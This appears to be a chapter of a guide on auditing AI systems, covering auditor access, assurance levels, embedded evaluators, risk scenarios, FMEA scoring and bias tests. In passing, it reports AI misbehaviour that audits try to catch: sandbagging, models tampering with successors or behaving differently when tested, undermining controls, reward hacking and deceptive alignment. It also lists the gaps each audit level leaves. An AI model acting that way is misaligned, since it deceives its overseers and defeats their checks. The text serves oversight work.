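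A company can offer more than this without giving auditors access to the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors test several versions, read the model's written reasoning, see the scores it gives to possible next words, and switch safety filters on and off. Testing a version without safeguards gives a rough idea of how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

White-box access lets auditors study a model's internal activity or retrain it to see what it can do. Brundage and colleagues would use this access to investigate "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the model's answers alone may not reveal it. Even auditors who understood the model's internals completely would not learn from them whether the hospital's doctors read its warnings.

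Documents can show what a company knew and when. If an incident log contains complaints about a fault and a later release checklist doesn't mention it, auditors have found a problem with the company's procedures as well as with the product. But documents can leave things out, and interviews with staff help show whether people follow the written policy when a deadline is close. Training data can show which groups are missing, and records of use can show what people actually ask for, although privacy law may limit who can see them.

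More access does not always make an audit more revealing. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it gives a limited view, and that analyzing a system's outputs from outside can often reveal more. Other interviewees suspected that companies give access only to people likely to say nice things about them. Platforms that offer data to researchers often make them explain their purpose in advance, which gives the company time to prepare. Platforms can also raise the price of their data, as Twitter and Reddit did when AI developers began collecting public posts to train models.

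Auditors with privileged access can repeat some of their tests on the public version of the product. If the results differ, the company may have given them a different system from the one its customers use.

Nearly 75% of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed took an internal approach, so they did not have to deal with such problems. But insiders can lack access too. When the drug company AstraZeneca had its AI development audited, outside suppliers had provided some of the training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

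### AI Assurance Levels

An audit finding of "no serious risks" means little unless readers know what the auditors could see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can provide. Auditors at each level also get the access granted at the levels below it. The costs are the researchers' rough estimates.

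| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled testing; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; safety documents; some training data and logs; staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
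| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; power to examine any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or several parties working together |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware and sites; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

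At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and agreeing on methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both.

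The levels mainly describe how far auditors can rule out mistakes and deception by the company, and give less information about how widely the auditors have searched for harm.

### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an auditor that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues against this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model may do damage while its developer is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that final tests could not have caught the cause of the 2026 breach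 at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo's remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Because they work by agreement with the company, they are closer to second-party auditors than to third-party ones.

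The nonprofit evaluator METR has worked with Anthropic both before and after this change. For a review that it updated in May 2026, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw far more than the public could, but it still relied on what the company chose to send.

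In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like" access. The details come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. The company encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

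OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce's staff will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the task as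 intended.

The agreements also settle who controls the reports. Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. These include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and calls this right essential to the pilot.

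The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information. Delaying publication briefly can also give a company time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it.

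Companies can protect their secrets and still let auditors in by giving them monitored laptops, as Anthropic does, or having them work on site. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments in which auditors can test a model but not copy it, and the company can't watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

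If auditors can comment on redactions, they can tell readers when something important may be missing, even if readers can't find out what. A delay can do more harm in an audit meant to uncover risks, since people may keep using the system while the auditors wait.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

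It is also unclear who should pay for this work in the long run. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit.

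## Turning a broad worry into a testable risk scenario

An audit often begins with a worry too broad to test, such as "harm to mental well-being". Auditors first have to turn it into risk scenarios. For each one, they specify whom the system could hurt, how, through which of its parts, and with what wider effect.

### From "harm to mental well-being" to a hypothesis

Meßmer and Degeling show how to do this with the video platform TikTok. Whether TikTok damages its users' mental health is hard to answer in general, partly because the effect may differ between people with a long-standing condition, people in a temporary crisis and people with neither. They narrow the worry by asking five questions:

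- **Who is affected?** An individual user.
- **What characterises this person?** The user is in their early 20s and in a personal crisis.
- **What is the harm?** The user sees far too many videos that describe or show self-harm.
- **How is the platform involved?** Its recommender system picks the videos for the "For You" feed, which is the first thing users see when they open the app.
- **What is the wider effect?** The mental health crisis among young adults may get worse.

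Different answers lead to different audits. If the affected people are activists who post encouraging videos about living with mental illness, the harm may be that TikTok hides their videos. If the advertising system is involved, the harm may come from adverts for drugs that no authority has assessed. The app may also hold a user's attention for so long, whatever the content, that they lose touch with friends and family who could have helped.

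Auditors don't have to prove every part of a scenario themselves. Meßmer and Degeling think existing research can support the claim that people in a crisis are vulnerable. The *Wall Street Journal* has already found cases in which TikTok led users into long runs of depressing videos. The audit would have to establish whether users' vulnerability and these runs of videos are connected.

The auditors also have to decide what "far too many" means and what result would count against the scenario. Suppose they set up 100 test accounts, all with a stated age of 22. They use half to linger on videos about loneliness and break-ups, and the other half to watch a mixture of ordinary videos. They never search for self-harm on any account. Before starting, they write down that the results will support the scenario if self-harm videos make up at least 1% of the videos shown to the "lonely" accounts, and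 at least three times the share shown to the other accounts. If the shares are about the same, or both are close to zero, the result counts against the scenario. They treat anything in between as inconclusive.

If both groups saw many self-harm videos, the hypothesis about people in a crisis would fail. But the auditors would have found a risk to a much larger group and should write a new scenario for it. Even a result that clearly supported the hypothesis would only show what the feed recommends, not that the videos made anyone ill.

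### Where scenarios come from

In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on four years of assessing algorithms for clients. They advise auditors to list possible harms as broadly as they can and rank them only afterwards, so that nobody drops a harm before the team has considered it. They start with research and news reports about similar technology, then talk to users, designers, developers and support staff.

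Learning about a fault can show who is at risk. If a self-driving car is poor at recognising small bodies, for example, auditors should consider the risk to children. Talking to the people a system affects can also uncover faults. Interviews with job applicants may reveal a problem with a hiring tool that its developers had not noticed.

A knowledgeable team can still miss common failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested this at two English hospitals. Teams from several professions listed what could go wrong when giving patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared these lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the kind of failure involved in 13 of them. In seven of the other nine, a patient had not received a dose, which was the most commonly reported failure.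 A senior doctor who reviewed the lists said the teams had also left out allergy checks.

The study was small and did not involve an algorithm, but it gives auditors a good reason to read incident records as well as consult experts. Incident records also have gaps, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A system that nobody has used yet has no incident records. Affected people can describe harms missing from the records, but finding risks that nobody has listed also requires a more open-ended search.

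### Risk taxonomies

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of kinds of risk, which auditors can use to check their own list for gaps. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 exist for AI. One of them, the MIT AI Risk Repository, contains over 1,700 risks, far too many for an audit team to work through. The three researchers work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and they criticise almost all taxonomies for naming risks without showing how to test for them.

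Version 3.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy, from July 2026, has 10 categories divided into 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Each subcategory has to fit a single test protocol. Eticas splits a risk if auditors would need two different methods to assess it, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. A full audit typically covers ten to thirty subcategories, so the team can estimate from the list how many tests to plan.

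The taxonomy also separates a risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can occur. A language model can leak personal data by revealing what somebody typed into it or by repeating details from its training data. Eticas illustrates the first mechanism with published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas gives this the worst grade, E, because it grades by the most serious result. The average, 45%, would not have shown how easily a few examples led the model to reveal addresses.

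Eticas gives leaks of training data the highest severity score once the leak rate reaches 30%, compared with 60% for data that a user typed in. It is stricter about training data because people whose details are in it may not know that they are exposed.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt. Eticas has published only 32 of the 70 subcategories and keeps most of its tests and thresholds private, so other auditors can adopt its names for risks but usually can't check whether they measure them the same way. The list also reflects the systems that Eticas has audited. None of its ten main categories is about mental health, for example, so a team examining TikTok using only those headings could easily miss the self-harm scenario.

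A taxonomy entry is also less specific than a scenario. Auditors can make "leak of personal data" testable by specifying, for instance, that a hospital's chatbot might give one patient's address to another patient.

### Scoring risks with failure mode and effects analysis

Auditors usually have more scenarios than they can test. One established way to rank them is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military introduced FMEA in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022).

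Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. A team lists what each part of a system is supposed to do and how it could fail. For every failure, the team identifies the effect, the cause and any existing way of detecting it, and scores each of these from 1 to 10. It then multiplies the scores:

**risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability**

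The detectability score is easy to misread because a high number means the failure is hard to detect. On the scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, 1 means detection is almost certain and 10 means it is almost impossible. As an example, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) scores a failure in software that looks for lesions in scans of cancer patients. It gives the failure 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detectability, which multiply to 240 out of a possible 1,000.

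The table applies the method to the earlier example of a hospital with one AI system for summaries and another for predictions. The scores are invented.

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits a dangerous drug allergy; a pharmacist usually notices | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Summary gives the wrong time for a routine appointment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
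| Prediction ranks patients with incomplete records too low | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |

The missing allergy and the wrong appointment time both score 36, although the first could kill a patient and the second would only inconvenience someone. Quality Digest gives a more extreme example from manufacturing, in which a defect that can kill a customer and one that is a minor annoyance both score 240 (10 × 8 × 3 and 3 × 8 × 10). Manufacturers knew about this problem, and their older rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

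The trouble comes from multiplying numbers that only show an order. As Shebl and colleagues explain, a score of 4 is higher than a score of 2 but does not mean "twice as much". Multiplication treats it as if it did, which gives odd results. With severity as the first number, failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192. If the team raises the severity of each by one point, the milder failure rises to 256 and the more serious one only to 216.

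The scores may also be poor guesses. The hospital teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Under-reporting could explain part of the gap, but the teams' scores did not correlate significantly with those in the incident records.

The occurrence score causes a further difficulty in a risk-uncovering audit, because the audit is supposed to help determine how often a failure happens. If the team guesses that a failure is rare and so doesn't test for it, nobody will discover that the guess was wrong.

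The detectability score has a better justification, since a failure that nobody notices can keep hurting people for years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extended form of FMEA to "deceptive alignment", in which an AI model only appears to share its developers' aims. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, and treats this combination as a reason to invest in studying the risk.

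### Other ways to set priorities

Carmakers have largely moved away from the multiplied score. According to *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, from the industry group AIAG, a handbook it wrote with its German counterpart replaces the risk priority number with "Action Priority" tables, and companies including General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen accept it. A team looks up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

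Meßmer and Degeling want auditors to sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority without using numbers. They consider it "borderline cynical" to put a figure on damage to someone's self-esteem, and impossible to establish objectively how likely such harm is. Priority depends on how many people could be affected, whether the harm is reversible, how easily someone could put it right and whether the platform already has safeguards. There is no "low" category, because the scenarios concern threats to fundamental rights. A scenario in which a feed promotes a fake medicine that poisons a young adult has high priority even if there are few victims, because nobody can undo the harm. Adverts that make users feel insecure about their bodies have normal priority on a general platform, since people see similar ones elsewhere, but could have high priority on a fashion platform.

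Hasan and colleagues multiply the size of a harm by its likelihood, then compare the result with that of the closest alternative that doesn't use AI. A self-driving car that hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do might have a lower priority, unless its accidents fall more heavily on particular neighbourhoods or on people of colour. This comparison helps auditors identify the harm the AI adds, but it can also make a serious harm look acceptable because the alternative is just as bad.

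In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team starts with the losses it wants to prevent. It maps who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives, then asks when taking an action, failing to take it or mistiming it would be dangerous. The method doesn't use likelihoods. TikTok's recommender, for example, controls what a user sees, and its feedback includes how long the user spends on each video. A distressed person may linger on a self-harm video without wanting to see more, but the recommender could respond by showing more. An FMEA team looking for broken parts might overlook this risk because every part is working as designed.

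Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The interviews suggested that both could give useful structure to this work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The study did not test whether either method finds more risks. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied parts of both to an image generator for professional artists.

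To uncover risks, it seems best to rank scenarios by how severe and reversible the harm would be, and to run at least a quick test before dismissing a severe one as unlikely. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the list of failures may be more valuable than the scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a version of FMEA that lists each failure with its causes and observable signs, which gives auditors a start on designing a test.

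### When the system has the wrong objective

Even a long list of possible failures can miss a system that performs its task well if the task itself is the problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case in American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

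The researchers examined one widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated this as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for the programme.

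The algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were, but an auditor who tested the scenario "the algorithm makes worse predictions for Black patients" by comparing predictions with actual costs would have missed this. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and white patients $4,995, so the algorithm would have looked fair. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm had correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients, who cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because of unequal access to care.

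To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the figure came from the simulated swaps, not from retraining the algorithm. When the original researchers trained new algorithms, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the target.

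An FMEA team might well have missed the problem. If it had defined the algorithm's function as "predict next year's costs", it would have looked for inaccurate cost predictions. Industry experts might not have objected either, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. The Eticas taxonomy now has a sub-group for whether a system measures what it claims to measure, but Eticas has not yet developed a test for it.

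Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to begin earlier, by asking who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the system. Auditors should also name every proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and ask why anyone thinks it represents that goal. For the hospital, this leads to a different scenario, in which a Black patient with several chronic illnesses misses out on extra care because the algorithm predicts cost instead of need, which widens the health gap between Black and white Americans. Evidence that Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score would support this scenario, while evidence that they are equally sick would count against it.

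The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced excess chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The new target is still a proxy. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, and found that Black patients were sicker on those measures too.

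## Measuring a suspected risk with test accounts, paired inputs, donated data and code

Auditors who suspect that TikTok shows too many self-harm videos to young people in a crisis can test this by searching the platform, setting up accounts that imitate such people, or asking real users for records of what they saw. Auditors can control different things with each method, which determines whether they can show that the system caused a difference or only that the difference exists.

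| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Can it show a cause? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Automatic requests that imitate no particular user | Search results, videos, prices or adverts | Rarely; it describes what the system offers | Misses whatever depends on a user's history |
| Sock puppets | Automated accounts with scripted profiles and behaviour | What the platform shows each account | Yes, for the feature the auditor varies | The accounts don't act like people, or the platform detects them |
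| Real users following instructions | People who carry out set tasks | The system's response to each person | Yes, if the auditor assigns the conditions | Few participants, often unusual ones |
| Donated data | Volunteers' records of their ordinary use | What real people saw | Seldom | Volunteers are not typical, and their records are incomplete |
| Paired inputs | Two inputs that differ in one attribute | Two decisions or scores | Yes, for the attribute as the test signals it | The attribute brings other differences with it |
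| Code review | Source code, sometimes with data and settings | The rules and signals the system can use | It shows a mechanism but not its effect | Missing models and settings; code that no longer runs |

Audit studies in social science are always experiments, in which researchers change something and measure the result. Many algorithm audits only observe, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of public platforms and found that 87 scraped data without imitating a particular user. This was the most common design, and it is one of the weakest for establishing causes. Another 48 audits imitated a particular user, usually with sock puppets, 32 relied on crowds of users, and one examined code. Three-quarters of the audits looked at content in English, and none looked at content in Hindi.

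### Scraping, test accounts and real users

For the self-harm scenario, Meßmer and Degeling suggest searching TikTok for related terms every day for 30 days. People would probably have to label the videos, because software may not recognise self-harm reliably. The result would indicate how much of this material users can find by searching, but not how often the "For You" feed recommends it to someone who never searched for it.

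Some platforms offer an official interface for collecting data, which is easier than scraping. Dhiraj Murthy used YouTube's interface to study whether its search and recommendations led to videos by the Islamic State group. He could find such videos in 2016, though not easily, and by 2020 YouTube appeared to have acted against them. But the interface couldn't show what YouTube recommended to people with a long viewing history. Auditors who use an official interface also have to trust the company's choice of data or check it against another source.

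Auditors can give sock puppets a usage history. In one study described by Meßmer and Degeling, researchers assigned 100,000 YouTube accounts to political positions from left to right and had each account watch 100 videos that matched its position. They concluded that YouTube's recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, to biased and increasingly radical content. Since the researchers chose what each account watched, they could attribute differences between the groups to the viewing history.

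Test accounts work only if the platform treats them as the auditors intended. Researchers created 25 accounts for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), gave them stated ages of 22 to 25, and trained them to appear left- or right-leaning. They checked about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether the feed reflected the intended politics. They retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. The exclusions made the comparison cleaner, but they also limited the results to users whose politics already shape their feed.

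A platform may also detect test accounts and treat them differently from people. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) routed its accounts through home internet connections in the United States, matched their language and time zone to the location, and tested the set-up against bot-detection software. It also used a language model to predict how a user with given interests would respond to each video. This makes the accounts' behaviour less mechanical, but the audit then depends on how well the model imitates people.

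The version of the product being tested also matters. Earlier audits of TikTok mainly used its website, so *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) develops a way to test the mobile app.

Auditors can give instructions to real people instead of inventing behaviour. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* calls this an "experimental user audit" and recommends it for traits that software can't easily imitate. For example, to find out how well facial recognition works for people with disabilities that affect their appearance, auditors need such people to stand in front of the camera. Recruiting many participants is hard, so these audits tend to be small.

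Volunteers can donate data from their ordinary use of a platform by installing a browser extension or by downloading their own records and passing them on. Diakopoulos considers this better evidence about a feed than data from simulated users, because it comes from real experience. However, volunteers are rarely a fair sample. When the DataSkop project collected YouTube recommendations before Germany's 2021 election, it recruited through public channels and reached some kinds of user more easily than others. Auditors also can't usually collect everything that shaped an old account. If a donor's TikTok feed is full of self-harm videos, auditors may be unable to tell whether TikTok introduced the subject or the donor had been looking for it.

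### How much identical accounts differ

Two accounts with the same age, location and history will still see different content. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) explain why this happens with search engines in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. The search company keeps updating its index of the web, and its data centres may hold slightly different versions of it. Results also depend on the user's location, and the company may be testing a new ranking on some users.

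An earlier search can also affect a later one, which the researchers call the carry-over effect. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for Urban Outfitters, a clothing chain, Google listed the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as in Boston. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from Kyrgyzstan, prevented the effect by using each sock puppet only once.

Auditors measure the remaining noise by giving a control account a twin that does exactly the same things at the same time. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) applied this method to Amazon. It counted a difference between treated and control accounts as personalisation only if it exceeded the difference between a control account and its twin.

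Suppose auditors train one TikTok account to linger on videos about loneliness, while two control accounts watch the same ordinary videos. The auditors then compare the next 100 videos in each feed. Between the two controls, 30% of the videos differ. Between the trained account and one of the controls, 45% differ. Lingering on videos about loneliness therefore accounts for about 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points. Without the second control, the auditors might have attributed all 45 points to it.

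The 15 points may be an underestimate, since the treatment could also have changed some items that would have differed by chance. The baseline is also uncertain, so the auditors need several pairs of twins. A difference of 45% stands out clearly if the pairs all differ by 29% to 31%, but hardly at all if they differ by anything from 20% to 44%.

Personalisation also isn't necessarily harmful, since the extra videos might all be about cooking. To test the scenario, the auditors have to compare the share of self-harm videos in each feed. The twin accounts can also show how much that share varies by chance.

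Hannák and colleagues measured search personalisation with real and artificial users. They paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run a set list of searches. After allowing for noise, they found that personalisation changed an average of 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's, figures they describe as lower bounds. They then created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as the profile, the browser or the search history. Only login status and location had an effect larger than the noise. The invented histories had no measurable effect, but a real person's much longer history might.

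### Testing the same CV under two names

A paired-input test is simpler to analyse because each input has its own control. Suppose that auditors send 2,000 CVs to a hiring tool twice, once under name A and once under name B. In 60 pairs, only the version with name A advances to an interview. In 30 pairs, only the version with name B does. In the other 1,910 pairs, the tool makes the same decision both times, so these pairs do not contribute to the gap:

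**gap = (60 − 30) ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 percentage points**

If the choice of name made no difference, each of the 90 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditors would expect about 45 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

**McNemar's statistic = (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10**

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of at least 10 less than 0.2% of the time. A more cautious version of the formula subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3. Both versions assume that the pairs are independent, so the auditors have to adjust for it if many of the CVs are for the same job.

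Auditors often report a selection-rate ratio instead of a gap. They divide the percentage of one group that advances by the percentage for the group with the highest rate. The bias audits that New York requires of hiring tools use these ratios, and an old rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio depends heavily on how many candidates the tool accepts overall, as this comparison of two invented tools shows.

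| | Lenient tool | Strict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions advance | 1,500 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Only name A advances | 60 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Only name B advances | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Neither advances | 410 pairs | 1,890 pairs |
| Selection rate for name A | 78% | 4% |
| Selection rate for name B | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Gap | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 10 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.98 | 0.63 |

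The names change the same number of decisions in both tools, yet only the strict one would fail the rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.98 also doesn't show that the tool ignores names, because the 60 decisions changed in one direction are partly cancelled out by the 30 changed in the other. If 300 decisions had changed in each direction, the ratio would have been exactly 1, even though the name decided the outcome for 600 CVs.

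### Fourteen language models as recruiters

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) reports a paired-input test of 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, the researchers wrote four pairs of invented candidates, making 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Each model was given one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a telephone interview.

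GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Of the 13 models released later, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the gaps in the other four could have been due to chance. Two of the nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe the change as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model.

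Their figures also show that a selection-rate ratio can be close to 1 even when the relative gap in rejection rates is much larger. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91% of all candidates, so its ratio was about 0.98. But it rejected roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones, so the Black-named group was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, although its group averages look even fairer, with a gap of 0.16 points and a ratio of about 0.99. It advanced only about 13% of candidates, and when it advanced a white-named candidate, it rejected the otherwise identical Black-named one more than 40% of the time. It did the reverse about as often, so the group averages barely differed.

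Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested a search system that ranks candidates' profiles. In each trial, the researchers gave every candidate in the pool the same name, then switched them all to another name. No candidate could gain an advantage from the name, yet in pools of 50, 77% of candidates changed rank, and the top candidate changed in 45.5% of trials.

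Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make the answers repeatable, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that it does not guarantee this. Auditors can measure this variation by sending some CVs twice under the same name, which provides a noise baseline, as twin accounts do.

A name also conveys more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked two language models about names without showing them a CV. One model judged the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 70% of ratings and the other did so in 100%, compared with at most 10% for Black and white names. A gap between Hispanic and white names could therefore come from assumptions about immigration.

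Adding more signals of identity makes the cause even harder to isolate. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but those versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". The researchers then gave 300 CVs the same wording in both versions and tested four models on them. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest.

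### Reading the code of X

Auditors can sometimes learn from a system's code why it behaves as it does. X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code for its recommender system in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) published an audit of the updated version in November 2026.

The code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer therefore started with the finished "For You" timeline and worked backwards. They listed the features that X said were active or new, found the code that adds each one to the timeline, and traced every signal it uses to its source. If the source was missing from the release, they recorded a "dead end". They sorted the components into four classes:

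- **Fully inspectable:** The release contains both the rule and its values. For example, the main ranking process drops posts more than 48 hours old.
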